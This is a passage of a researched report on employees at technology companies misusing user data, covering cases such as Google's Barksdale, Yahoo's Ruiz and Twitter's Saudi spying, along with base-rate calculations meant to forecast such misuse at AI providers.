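# Employee Misuse of User Data at Tech Companies and What It Predicts for AI Providers

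## What counts as insider misuse of user data, and what is a base rate?

In July 2010 Google fired David Barksdale, an engineer who maintained and troubleshot its sites, for breaking its privacy policies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Google fires employee for snooping on users*. Barksdale had allegedly used his work access to look into the accounts of four teenagers from a Seattle technology group.

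Insider misuse of user data happens when someone who works for a company or one of its suppliers uses their work access for another purpose, such as reading an acquaintance's messages or selling a stranger's address. Unlike a hacker, an insider doesn't need to break in. According to Vice's *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse*, reporters at Motherboard, a technology site, have also uncovered cases at Facebook, Snapchat and MySpace. The companies that run AI chatbots now hold similarly private material in their users' conversations, and they also run models that can read it.

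### Who counts as an insider, and what counts as misuse

Security bodies do not agree on what an insider is. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two definitions, one covering anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources and the other covering only people who use their access in ways that those who granted it did not approve. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) long used the narrow definition but switched to the broad one in May 2023, partly because a literature review found that most definitions were based on access and did not include malice. It now uses a separate term, "insider threat", for people who intend to cause harm or are likely to.

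A rate of insider misuse can be computed only if "insider" includes people who don't abuse their access. The useful definition is therefore a broad one, covering any employee, contractor or supplier's worker who has legitimate access to a company's systems. *Understanding Adversaries*, a chapter by Adkins, Huska and Barnason in a book by Google engineers, also includes auditors, outside app developers and even roommates, since a roommate can pick up a work laptop. For user data, contractors and vendors matter more than these groups, because companies often hire outside firms to answer support requests.

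User content is what people type, upload, say or generate in a service, plus stored summaries such as the "memories" a chatbot keeps about its user. The summaries are listed separately because companies' definitions may not cover them. Google's cloud contracts, for instance, define customer data as data that customers or end users provide, which may not include a chatbot's notes about them.

Misuse is access to or use of user data for a purpose the job does not require, whether or not the system allowed it. An engineer who opens a mailbox to fix a fault is doing the job, but opening it to read a former partner's messages is misuse, even though the two visits can look identical in the records. This definition excludes accidents. Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) counts unintentional harm as part of the insider threat, which makes sense for a security team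 that has to prevent both accidents and deliberate misuse, but opening the wrong file by mistake is not evidence of how often people snoop.

### Four things that news reports run together

Stories about "employees reading your data" can describe four different kinds of events. In the first, an individual employee misuses data for private reasons and against company rules.

In company-ordered tracking, managers direct staff to use user data against someone, such as a journalist or a critic. Controls that work on a lone snooper are much less effective here. For example, requiring a colleague to approve each lookup offers weak protection when that colleague answers to the same boss.

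Authorised human review means staff or contractors reading user content with the company's permission, for example to rate a chatbot's answers or check for abuse. Users may be surprised by it and may object, with good reason, but it isn't misuse as defined above, and if counted it would far outnumber the real cases. It still matters when calculating the base rate, because every reviewer is one more person with access.

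An outside breach is committed by someone with no legitimate access. The line between this and insider misuse is sometimes blurry. If a criminal steals an engineer's password, the records show the engineer's name, so investigators have to rule out a stolen password before they accuse anyone. If a criminal bribes the engineer instead, the engineer has committed misuse, even though an outsider paid for it.

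Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, attributes just under 4% of breaches to deliberate misuse by insiders and nearly 9% to staff errors, with outsiders behind most of the rest. The share blamed on insiders therefore depends heavily on whether errors count. The 4% figure is also a poor guide to snooping, because convenience was the motive in 60% of the misuse breaches. Verizon's example is an employee who emails company files to a personal account to work from home. A share of breaches is not a rate per worker, since it would fall in any year when hackers were unusually busy, even if staff behaved exactly as before.

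### Why staff have access, and how they get it

Most services would be hard to run if no employee could see user data. In documentation last updated in February 2025, Google Cloud, which rents computing and storage to businesses, gives four reasons for its staff to open customer data. The first is customer support requests, which Google Cloud elsewhere names as the most common reason. The second is system failures, after which engineers must recover the data. The third is legal requests from courts and police, for which only the legal team can create a valid justification. The fourth is the company's own reviews for fraud, abuse, security and compliance. For example, if a customer's machine starts mining bitcoin, someone may look inside and find malware.

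Companies that run consumer services also give employees access to user data so they can build the product. In *Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of the Google engineers' book, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues imagine a keyboard app that recommends memes. The company has no proper test environment, so it gives its data analysts read and write access to all the raw user data. AI providers do something similar when they have people read conversations and grade the answers to help train the next model.

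Google Cloud staff have no access to customer data by default. To get access, a worker must be on a list of people cleared for that kind of data, use a trusted device, sign in with a physical security key and give a reason, such as a support ticket number, which a tool checks against the worker's role. Some tools also require approval from a second qualified employee, and customers who have signed up for the Access Approval option must agree as well. Access is temporary and no wider than the role needs, which is the principle of least privilege. The system logs who opened which data and when, and software scans the log for signs of abuse. Security staff from outside the engineering teams investigate anything suspicious.

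Nobody can check thousands of entries in which support workers give "helping customer" as their reason for viewing user data. Barrett and colleagues explain that if workers must enter a case number instead, a program can confirm that the data on the screen belonged to the customer who opened that case.

These controls are weaker in emergencies. During an outage, Google Cloud's engineers can reach customer data without the customer's approval, though the tools still log it. Many companies also keep a "breakglass" route that bypasses the normal permission checks completely. The log may then show only that someone opened a powerful session, not what they did in it, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many of the tools meant to record what happens inside. They mainly recommend that teammates review each emergency session, because a teammate will notice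 when someone keeps opening things the work doesn't call for.

This is Google's account of its own design, and the fullest version covers business customers. It doesn't show how often the controls catch anyone, and a young company may have few such controls. A Google spokesperson told Vice that the number of violations was "consistently low". That may well be true, but a base rate also requires the number of people and the time period.

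### Turning cases into a rate

A base rate is how often an event happens in a comparable group, called the reference class, and it serves as the starting estimate for a new case. For misuse, the natural unit is the person-year, meaning one person with access for one year.

Take an invented company where 2,000 people can open user data. Over two years it catches 4 of them misusing it.

2,000 people × 2 years = 4,000 person-years

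4 cases ÷ 4,000 person-years = 1 case per 1,000 person-years

Epidemiologists measure disease the same way. Columbia University's *Incidence Rate* page defines the rate as new cases divided by the total time people were under observation, which accounts for those who leave early. Suppose half of the 2,000 quit after six months and the company did not replace them. Those who stayed would contribute 2,000 person-years and those who left would contribute 500, so the same 4 cases would give a rate of 1.6 per 1,000 person-years.

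A case, for this purpose, is one person, however many accounts that person opened. Barksdale's four teenagers make one case.

The easiest mistake is to divide by total headcount, which companies publish far more readily than the number of staff who can read messages. If the invented company employs 20,000 people, dividing by all of them lowers the rate tenfold, to 0.1 per 1,000 person-years, even though the amount of misuse is the same.

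As CTSpedia's *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time* points out, person-years count 2 people followed for 50 years the same as 100 people followed for one, which is reasonable only if the rate stays constant. If a company tightened its permissions halfway through a ten-year period, one figure for the decade averages the rates of two rather different workplaces. Small counts also make a rate uncertain. If cases arise independently, an observed count of 4 is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 1 to about 10, so the invented rate of 1 per 1,000 could be 0.3 or 2.6.

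### Correcting for the cases nobody finds

So far the sum covers only misuse that the company caught. Catching it is hard because, as Verizon notes, insiders often use access that the company legitimately gave them for their work. The share of actual misuse that a company finds is its detection rate, and the correction is a single division:

estimated cases = known cases ÷ detection rate

With a detection rate of 25%, the 4 known cases become an estimated 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16, and the rate rises from 1 to 4 per 1,000 person-years. For a hypothetical chatbot company where 500 people can open conversations, this correction raises the forecast from one case every two years to two cases a year.

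The estimate depends on the 25% detection rate. At 50%, the 4 known cases would imply 8 in total, and at 10% they would imply 40. A company can't calculate its detection rate from its own case list, because the list omits the cases it missed. It needs an independent check, such as auditing a random sample of past lookups closely enough to determine whether each had a work purpose. If that audit found 8 people who had misused data and the company had previously caught only 2 of them, the detection rate would be about 25%.

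A single detection rate also hides differences between offenders. Suppose the company catches half of its careless snoopers but only 5% of its careful ones, and that 3 of the 4 known cases were careless. The 3 careless cases imply 6 careless snoopers and the one careful case implies 20 careful ones, so the total is 26 instead of 16. If the company had caught no careful snoopers, the formula would wrongly estimate that there were none. The estimate can also be too high if some of the people the company dismissed had done nothing wrong.

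Companies find only some of the misuse that occurs, and the public hears about only some of what they find. Vice's figures on Google, for example, came from a leaked internal document. If a company finds a quarter of its misuse cases and a quarter of those reach the press, 4 published cases would mean 64 actual cases.

### Choosing the comparison

There are two ways to estimate how much misuse a particular AI provider will have. The inside view starts from the provider's particulars, such as careful hiring, good logs and staff who seem decent. The outside view starts from what happened at similar companies and adjusts from there. Its formal version is reference class forecasting, in which the forecaster moves an initial guess towards the average of the class and widens the range of uncertainty to match the spread within the class. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces the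 method to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who thought that neglecting the distribution of past outcomes was perhaps the major source of error in forecasting.

The case for the outside view comes largely from planning big projects. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013) judges it much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate when forecasters apply both with equal skill. Applying it to staff misconduct is an analogy, though a sensible one, since companies have an incentive to think well of their own people. The outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes finding comparable cases with valid data as its hardest and most time-consuming part. This is harder for misuse than for infrastructure because misuse can be hidden. New technologies make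 it harder still to choose comparable cases, although *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* concludes that such ventures are especially likely to benefit from the outside view.

More data will not settle which group's base rate to use. A contractor who grades chatbot answers is a technology worker, a contractor, a reader of intimate records and quite possibly a newcomer at a young firm. Each of those groups may have its own rate of misuse, and arithmetic cannot determine which is the right one. Using personal judgement instead of frequencies does not avoid the problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Hájek argues that the main rival accounts of probability, including the one that treats it as degree of belief, run into versions of the same difficulty.

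The obvious source of a base rate for AI providers is the record of earlier technology companies. The question is whether the rate at which those companies' staff misused user data, corrected for undetected cases, is a reasonable starting estimate for people inside companies that store users' conversations with AI and also run the models that can read them.

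## How have tech workers used customer data for personal ends?

In most documented cases at earlier technology companies, a worker looked up someone they already knew, often a former partner. The evidence is uneven, since only the Yahoo case seems to have ended in a criminal conviction and most public information about the MySpace, Snapchat and Lyft cases comes from employees who spoke anonymously.

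### Looking up people they knew

David Barksdale, the engineer whom Google fired in 2010, was 27 and worked in the company's office in Kirkland, Washington, according to Fox News. He read emails and chats in the teenagers' accounts, and Vice also mentions a 15-year-old boy's call logs from Google Voice, the company's phone service. The Next Web (2010) reported that he often taunted the teenagers, boys and girls, with what he found. When one of them blocked him, he used his access to unblock himself. A source close to the story saw no strong sexual motive. The taunts suggest Barksdale wanted the teenagers to know what he could see.

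Google engineer David Barksdale spied on teenagers for months, according to *Four Questions Google Still Needs to Answer About Its Creepy Engineer*, a follow-up by Gawker, the gossip site that broke the story. Route Fifty's *Google fires engineer for stalking* (2010) reports that Google easily found his activity in its log files after the teenagers' parents complained. Google presented the dismissal as a sign that its controls worked, but it seems to have checked the logs only after people outside the company gave it a reason to. In its statement, Google also promised to spend much more time auditing logs, which suggests that it had not been spending enough.

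Barksdale faced no criminal charges. Google did not go to the police, reportedly because one family wanted to stay anonymous, but Gawker objected that at least three other families were apparently willing. Google also confirmed that it had fired an employee before Barksdale for breaking its privacy policies. It said only that a "limited number" of staff needed this kind of access.

Staff at MySpace did something similar at around the same time or a little earlier. MySpace was then one of the largest social networks, and its 100 millionth user signed up in autumn 2006. In 2019 Vice's Motherboard described an internal MySpace tool called Overlord, which showed employees users' messages and passwords. MySpace had built it to moderate the site and answer police requests. One former employee said colleagues used it to get the login details of boyfriends and girlfriends. Another assumed that former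 partners were targets but was not sure.

Overlord was unusually dangerous because it showed passwords in readable form. Companies normally store a password as a hash, a scrambled version that staff can't read but the system can use to check a login. A MySpace worker who copied a password from Overlord could keep using it after losing access to the tool, until the user changed it.

Four former workers told Motherboard that MySpace had fired people for abusing Overlord, though none said how many. They said managers could compare the accounts a worker had looked up with the worker's own MySpace friends, to see whether any were contacts or former partners. Managers could also check who had opened an account, and they immediately fired workers who had opened one with no link to a support case. Hemanshu Nigam, MySpace's security chief from 2006 to 2010, described strict access controls, training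 and a policy of no second chances. Workers misused the tool anyway, although it isn't clear how much of this happened before Nigam tightened the rules.

Motherboard's evidence about Snapchat, published a month before the MySpace story, is thinner. Snap built a tool called SnapLion to answer court orders and subpoenas. By the time of the report, the teams that handled spam, abuse, customer operations and security also had access, and staff used it to reset the passwords of hacked accounts. Snap's internal tools could show users' phone numbers, email addresses, saved photos and videos and, in some cases, location. Many people chose Snapchat because their messages would disappear, so they may not have expected the company to hold that much data.

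Two former Snap employees said that several colleagues had used their access to spy on users "a few times" some years earlier. Motherboard couldn't establish which system they had used, so the common claim that they used SnapLion is unconfirmed. One source thought that SnapLion had once lacked adequate logging. If so, Snap may not have a full record of that period.

A Snap spokesperson disputed the story, calling any perception that employees "might be spying" on users "wholly inaccurate" in a statement that appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Snapchat employees allegedly spied on users with internal tool; co. denies allegation*. The denial is about the present, whereas the former employees described events from several years earlier, so both could be right. A former senior security employee at Snap also declined to deny that abuse had happened. Some misuse therefore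 seems likely, but nobody has said how much occurred or described anyone being dismissed for it.

### The Facebook dismissal of 2018

In late April 2018, a Facebook security engineer bragged to a woman he had met on Tinder about using his position to stalk women online. She passed his messages to Jackie Stokes, founder of the firm Spyglass Security. Stokes posted about them on a Sunday night and identified the man as a Facebook employee by matching his Tinder photo to his profiles on other sites, according to *Facebook Engineer Accused of Stalking Women Online Using Company Data* (Donnelly, 2018). Senior Facebook staff contacted her, and she gave what she had to Alex Stamos, the company's security chief. Facebook fired the engineer that Tuesday.

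The public evidence against him is his own boast, and people exaggerate on dating apps. Stokes wrote only of "possible" privileged access. But Facebook could check its own records before firing him, which makes the claim more believable. The company would not discuss an individual employee, so it is unclear what he opened, how many women he looked up, or for how long.

Facebook had fired other employees for abusing user data before him, according to *Sources*, a Motherboard article published soon after his dismissal. One former employee told Cox that Facebook had already fired several people for such abuse, including for stalking former partners, by the time that employee joined. Another knew of three dismissals over mishandled data, one of which involved stalking. The two accounts may well overlap, so their numbers can't be added together. Facebook declined to tell Motherboard how many employees,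 or what percentage, could see sensitive user data.

Cox's sources also described Facebook's controls. Access depended on an employee's role, and staff could request more. Before opening non-public information about a user, an employee saw a pop-up asking whether they had authorisation and a work reason. Facebook said it also ran automated systems to detect and prevent abuse. Several sources praised these measures, but one of them added that the company trusted the security team, which had some of the most powerful access to user data, more than other departments and that abuse there was harder to detect.

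Facebook also notified employees when a colleague opened their personal profile, which staff called a "Sauron alert." *Facebook, Uber and the Trouble With “God View”* (Roberts, 2018) repeats the Wall Street Journal's finding that Facebook's two billion other users had no such protection. This matters because people are good at judging whether someone had a legitimate reason to look them up. An automated check may not flag a security engineer who opens a user's profile, but a woman who has just turned him down would immediately understand why he did it.

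There are practical objections to notifying users every time an employee opens their account. Facebook could hardly alert a suspect in a fraud inquiry, and users who got an alert whenever support staff opened their account might soon ignore them all. These objections are weaker for the suspicious lookups, which have no support case or investigation behind them.

### Lyft's open access

At the ride-hailing company Lyft, too many employees seem to have had access to customer data. In January 2018 an anonymous poster who claimed to be a current or former employee wrote online that staff were tracking their romantic partners' rides and looking up celebrities, including Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Lyft said such behaviour would be grounds for dismissal, the Express Tribune reported in *Lyft probes allegations of employees misusing customer data*.

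Lyft staff in many departments could see riders' contact details and routes, according to The Next Web's *Lyft investigates claims of employees peeking at riders’ contact info and destinations* (2018). They needed the data to fix customers' problems, analyse usage and investigate fraud, but sources said that employees routinely abused this access. Ride data can reveal more than a phone number, such as where a former partner now spends the night. Uber employees had also used ride data to track former girlfriends and celebrities.

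Lyft said that it logged every lookup of a rider. CNN's *Lyft Responds To Allegations Of Employees Snooping On Riders* (2018) pointed out that the company should have been able to find out easily who had opened Zuckerberg's record. Yet Lyft also said that nobody had previously raised the issue with its legal team or executives. If the post was accurate, Lyft's logs had recorded routine snooping that nobody with the authority to stop it knew about.

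Lyft investigated and then changed its practices. Drange reported in *Lyft Moves to Restrict Employee Access to Customer Data* that the company had narrowed access and added an on-screen warning that it logged lookups and might audit them. New staff also received training on the subject when they joined. According to The Drive's *Lyft’s New Data Restrictions May Not Be Enough*, employees said that customer data was still relatively easy to reach. Lyft does not appear to have announced how many people it found misusing data, or whether it fired any of them.

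### Collecting private images

In a much larger case, Yahoo software engineer Reyes Daniel Ruiz pleaded guilty in September 2019 to breaking into about 6,000 Yahoo accounts, mainly to look for sexual images and videos. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Yahoo Software Engineer Pleads Guilty To Using Work Access* reports these details, which are the firmest evidence in any of these cases because Ruiz admitted them in court.

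Ruiz cracked users' passwords and used Yahoo's internal systems to get into their accounts. He targeted younger women, including friends and colleagues, and kept copies at home of what he found. He then used the Yahoo accounts to break into the same people's accounts on other services, including iCloud, Facebook, Gmail and Dropbox. Access to an email account helps with this because services send password resets there. The companies running those services had never employed him, so their controls on staff could not have stopped him.

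Other Yahoo engineers noticed suspicious activity on accounts on 21 June 2018, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Account-Snooping Yahoo Engineer Escapes Jail Time*. Ruiz left work early that day and began destroying the evidence, which he admitted when the FBI searched his home two months later. Bitdefender, a security company, mentions a list of people he intended to target next. The Justice Department's announcement does not include a start date, so it isn't clear how long he had gone unnoticed.

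Ruiz faced up to five years in prison. The U.S. District Court's *Judgment in Criminal Case* (2020) instead sentenced him to five years' probation. He also had to pay a $5,000 fine and more than $115,000 in restitution, and serve home confinement, which Infosecurity Magazine reported as 12 months. He had no criminal record and had not distributed the images, which Bitdefender thought had probably counted in his favour.

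A recent case in London may turn out to resemble his, but so far it rests largely on allegations. In November 2025 police arrested a former engineer at Meta, Facebook's parent company, on suspicion of unauthorised access to computer material. They allege that while he worked there he got round the company's internal detection systems and downloaded about 30,000 private images belonging to Facebook users. The Press Association, a news agency, found the allegations in court papers and made them public in April 2026, in a story that STV News ran as *Facebook worker faces criminal probe for ‘downloading 30,000 private pictures’*.

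Meta has confirmed that it dismissed the employee. It said that it had discovered the "improper access" more than a year earlier, and had notified the affected users, referred the matter to law enforcement and strengthened its security. Its statement did not give the number of images or address the claim that the employee evaded its detection systems, so both are still police allegations.

Meta must have found the misuse by about April 2025, at least seven months before the arrest and about a year before the public heard of it. The Next Web's *Former Meta engineer probed over 30,000 private Facebook photos* (2026) reported that the FBI had referred the case to London's Metropolitan Police, which may explain part of the delay. Meta says it told the people affected, but it has not said when.

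The engineer, who is in his thirties according to Information Age, was on police bail when the story broke, meaning he had been released while police investigated. Highbury Magistrates' Court had recently agreed to change his bail conditions, according to Sky News' *Facebook worker investigated by police after download of 30,000 private images* (2026), and he was due to report to police again in May 2026. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no reports of a charge or trial.

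Nobody has publicly suggested a motive. It is also not known whether the images were intimate, whether the engineer knew anyone in them, or how many users they came from. The Next Web wrote that the photos were now "in circulation" outside Facebook, but it gave no source, and neither Meta's statement nor the published allegations mention him passing them on. Sexual interest is only a guess, based on the Ruiz case, and 30,000 images could have other uses, so this may not be a case of misuse for personal ends.

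How Meta found out is also unclear. The Next Web inferred that the company's internal controls eventually flagged the activity, but a tip from a colleague would fit Meta's statement just as well. If the police are right, the engineer got past the kind of automated systems that Facebook cited as a safeguard in 2018.

The London engineer adds only one case to a base rate, but the number of images affects the expected harm. A company could halve its number of snoopers and still see more harm if one of the rest took thousands of files.

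### What the cases have in common

Almost everyone involved had access because their job called for it. Ruiz is a partial exception, since he also cracked passwords. Four of the cases concern an individual, and all four were engineers. At MySpace and Snap, the tools were for staff who handled support, moderation or police requests. Four individuals are too few to show that engineers misuse data more often than support workers do, and nobody has published how many people in each job had access.

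The victims were often women, or people the insider knew. Cases at MySpace, Facebook and Lyft involved former partners, and Ruiz targeted friends and colleagues. Celebrities, as at Lyft, seem to be the main strangers whom staff looked up individually. This makes sense, since most people have little reason to read the messages of someone they have never heard of.

Some of the pattern, though, may come from how companies and victims find misuse. MySpace's comparison with friends lists could only catch workers who looked up their friends. Barksdale's victims could complain because they knew him and he let them see what he had learned. Both ways of finding misuse would be less likely to catch someone who quietly read a stranger's mail. Ruiz got into about 6,000 accounts, far more than anyone's circle of friends, so insiders do not always target only people they know.

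Barksdale gave himself away by taunting his victims, and the Facebook engineer did so by boasting to a date. Most snoopers are probably more careful.

Most of the workers whom companies caught lost their jobs but, as far as the public knows, faced no other penalty. Legal uncertainty was one reason. In 2018 William McGeveran, a privacy scholar at the University of Minnesota, told Roberts that prosecutors might try the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought such a case would be difficult because some courts had ruled that a worker with permission to see data for one purpose does not break that law by using it for another. Ruiz's conviction doesn't settle the question, since breaking users' passwords is much easier to describe as unauthorised. Suing may not help victims much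 either. In 1998 a Wal-Mart photo worker copied a customer's nude pictures and showed them around town. The customer won in court but could collect only from the worker, who had little money.

In cases where the public knows how the misuse was discovered, people usually noticed it before software did. Parents reported Barksdale, a would-be date exposed the Facebook engineer, and an anonymous post started Lyft's investigation. Ruiz's fellow engineers at Yahoo spotted the strange activity, possibly while looking at an automated alert. MySpace is the clearest example of a company finding misuse through its own checks, and even there managers did the comparing. Logs mattered in several of these cases, mostly to confirm existing suspicions.

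Software may catch more people than the public cases suggest. One of Cox's sources said that companies do not usually report these incidents publicly, and Roberts saw little incentive for them to do so. A victim may talk to a journalist or post a stalker's text messages, but when an automated alert leads to a quiet dismissal, usually only the company and the person it fired know.

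## Who has misused user data for money or for a government?

Some insiders misuse data because someone outside the company pays them to. The buyer may be a government that wants to identify its critics or a thief who wants to rob customers. An insider can also profit alone, by betting on information the company has not yet made public.

### What changes when someone pays

A paid insider usually doesn't know the victims, because the buyer chooses them. MySpace's check, which compared workers' lookups with their friends lists, would miss this kind of insider, and the victims can't recognise a snooper they have never met. Barksdale wanted the teenagers to know what he could see, but someone who sells data has reason to stay hidden, because being found out would end the income and could lead to prison.

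Payment does create evidence of its own, since money has to reach the insider and at least one other person knows about the deal.

Bribery also makes past rates of misuse a worse guide to future ones. Personal snooping depends mostly on the people a company employs, while bribery depends on how much the company's data is worth to outsiders and how many workers they approach. A company with years of good conduct could see several cases soon after a criminal group starts messaging its support staff. These cases are not independent, because one recruit can introduce the next, so uncertainty ranges that assume independence, like the earlier one for the invented company, are too narrow for recruited insiders.

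### Twitter and Saudi Arabia

Ahmad Abouammo joined Twitter, now X, in 2013 to look after influential users in the Middle East and North Africa, where half of the company's users were in Saudi Arabia. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for some Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes what followed in its opinion in his case, *United States v. Abouammo* (2024).

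Binasaker first asked for the prince's account to be verified. Then an employee of MiSK, the prince's foundation, reported an account impersonating the prince. Passing on such requests was part of Abouammo's job. In London that December, Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, a widely followed anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption, and Binasaker later emailed Abouammo a file on it.

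Abouammo could use a tool called Profile Viewer to see the email address, phone number and IP addresses (which can reveal a user's location) for any username. Twitter's records show that he looked up @mujtahidd repeatedly between the London meeting and February 2015. That February he also looked up @HSANATT, an account that Binasaker had emailed him about and that Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official. Handling impersonation complaints was part of his normal work, so a reviewer who saw only the @HSANATT lookup might well have approved it.

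Binasaker wired $100,000 that month to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. He sent another $100,000 in July 2015 and $100,000 more in January 2016. Abouammo had left Twitter in May 2015, but he replied to the July payment by asking, "Need anything from Twitter?"

By then Abouammo had introduced Binasaker to Ali Alzabarah, a site reliability engineer who kept the service running and could open more user data than Abouammo could. Alzabarah met Binasaker in Washington in May 2015. The Associated Press, citing the criminal complaint, reported that Alzabarah began opening users' private data in bulk within a week of returning to San Francisco. Investigators counted more than 6,000 users whose data he had opened, including at least 33 whose details Saudi police had sought from Twitter through emergency requests.

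That overlap might have exposed him. A site reliability engineer has little reason to open the accounts that a foreign police force is asking about, and a company has records of both the accounts its engineers open and the accounts police ask about.

Twitter questioned Alzabarah in December 2015. The New York Times later reported that someone had warned the company late that year that Saudi operatives had groomed him. He admitted opening the data but said he did it out of curiosity. Twitter put him on leave, took his laptop and had him escorted out. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his family, resigning by email on the way, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*. He then went to work for MiSK.

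A spy who is caught can claim curiosity, as an ordinary snooper would, and the access log looks much the same in both cases. If the company accepts the excuse and quietly dismisses the spy, it will record the case as snooping. Some of the dismissals at other companies could have involved paid spying that nobody investigated further.

### The case against Abouammo

FBI agents questioned Abouammo in October 2018, nearly four years after his first lookup of @mujtahidd. He told them the watch was "plasticky and cheap" and worth about $500. He also said that Binasaker had paid him for consulting work, and he went upstairs to fetch an invoice. About half an hour later he emailed them one, and the file's metadata showed that he had created it while they waited downstairs.

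In August 2022 a jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five counts of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, the value of the watch plus two of the three payments.

Abouammo and Binasaker used WhatsApp, an encrypted messaging service, and investigators never recovered the messages. The trial judge found no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed on the data, but a "significant amount" of circumstantial evidence, such as the timing of the emails, lookups and payments. That seems a fair reading, since it is hard to think of an innocent service worth $300,000 that required a dissident's phone number. Without the payments, though, prosecutors would have had little evidence beyond his opening two accounts in a tool he had permission to use.

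In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld all of Abouammo's convictions but ordered a new sentence, because the trial court had used an outdated measure of the victims' loss (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case*, 2024). He left prison in June 2025. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out his conviction for falsifying the invoice, because he had created it in Seattle and prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco. The Court left his other convictions in place (Raymond, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, 2026) and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit. There seem to be no reports of a new sentence as of early December 2026.

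Prosecutors also charged Alzabarah and Ahmed Almutairi, a Saudi social media executive accused of acting as a go-between. In 2019 prosecutors believed both men were in Saudi Arabia, so no court has tested the allegations about the 6,000 accounts, which are the larger part of the case.

### What the lookups could lead to

A phone number or email address can identify an anonymous critic. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi Arabia had detained her brother, a humanitarian worker, over a satirical Twitter account, and that he had suffered beatings and electric shocks in custody. The Ninth Circuit's opinion does not name him, but the description fits Abdulrahman al-Sadhan. ALQST's *Abdulrahman al-Sadhan*, a profile by a Saudi human rights group, records that police arrested him in March 2018 and that he is serving 20 years.

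The appeals court's summary of her testimony doesn't mention either Twitter employee opening her brother's account, so it is unclear whether the scheme led to his arrest. Her testimony still shows the added danger when a government buys user data. A former partner who reads someone's messages can do serious harm, but a government can also imprison that person for 20 years.

The complaint alleged that neither man's job required access to users' private information. Mike Chapple, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Notre Dame, told the Associated Press that the scheme would have been impossible if Twitter had restricted such data to as few employees as possible. That is probably too strong, because some employees need access to handle impersonation complaints and account recovery. Binasaker could have looked for one of them instead, though he would have had far fewer people to choose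 from.

Twitter's controls may have stayed weak for years. Peiter Zatko, its security lead from 2020 to 2022, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that about half of its 10,000 employees had access to live systems and user data, and that nobody logged what engineers did there. Prosecutors could reconstruct Abouammo's lookups because Profile Viewer kept records. If Zatko was right, an engineer who accessed user data directly through the live systems a few years later might have left no record of it.

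### Bribing support workers

Criminals also recruit support workers, who are cheaper to bribe than engineers. In May 2025 Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had paid support workers outside the United States to copy customer records, then demanded a ransom to keep quiet about it. Coinbase refused to pay. The records did not include passwords, but a thief who knows a customer's name, contact details and balance can call the customer, pose as the company and persuade them to move coins to the thief's account. Unlike a card payment, a cryptocurrency transfer is very hard to reverse.

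By Coinbase's account, its monitoring had already caught individual workers opening records without a business reason, and it had dismissed them. It realised the cases were part of a single campaign only when the ransom demand arrived. Monitoring that checks each worker separately can therefore catch each one and still miss the buyer, who then recruits another worker.

Some invented figures show why support staff are attractive targets. Suppose a worker earns $500 a month and would need six months to find a similar job, so dismissal costs $3,000. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected cost of taking a bribe is:

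0.10 × $3,000 = $300

A buyer can tempt a worker who thinks only of the money by offering more than the worker expects to lose by being caught. If the company raises the chance of detection to 50%, the bribe needed rises to $1,500, which is still cheap for a thief who expects to steal $50,000 with the records. Most people would refuse on principle, and the prospect of prison is a further deterrent, but the buyer needs only a few to accept. Limiting how many records one worker can open also helps, because the buyer gets less data for the bribe.

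In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had dismissed or disciplined employees and contractors for taking over users' accounts, in some cases for bribes. They had used an internal tool for restoring access to people who were locked out. Some of the contractors were security guards, who had the tool even though their job did not involve user accounts.

A worker who sells account recovery can end up giving a hijacker the owner's private messages and locking the owner out, because an insider who skips the normal checks can't tell the owner from a hijacker with the same story. The practice may still look harmless, since many buyers really have lost their accounts and can't get help any other way.

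### Betting on what people searched for

On 27 May 2026 US prosecutors unsealed charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google employee living in Switzerland. They accuse him of using unpublished search rankings to win about $1.2 million on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) describes him as an information security engineer, and Fortune (2026) reported that he had worked for Google since 2014.

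Google publishes its Year in Search lists every December. They show which people and topics drew the most interest, but can't be used to work out what any one person typed. An early look at them was still valuable because Polymarket users were betting on the lists. On Polymarket, a "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price roughly reflects the odds that traders give the event. Someone who already knows the answer is yes can spend $1,000 on 50,000 shares at 2 cents each and receive $50,000.

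Spagnuolo allegedly bet, correctly, that the singer d4vd would be the most searched person of 2025, when the market put the probability near zero. The US commodities regulator, the CFTC, alleges that he traded at least 23 contracts on the lists with near-perfect accuracy, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Sues Google Employee Over Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket*. He risked about $2.75 million between mid-October and early December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, which implies a return of roughly 44% in seven weeks.

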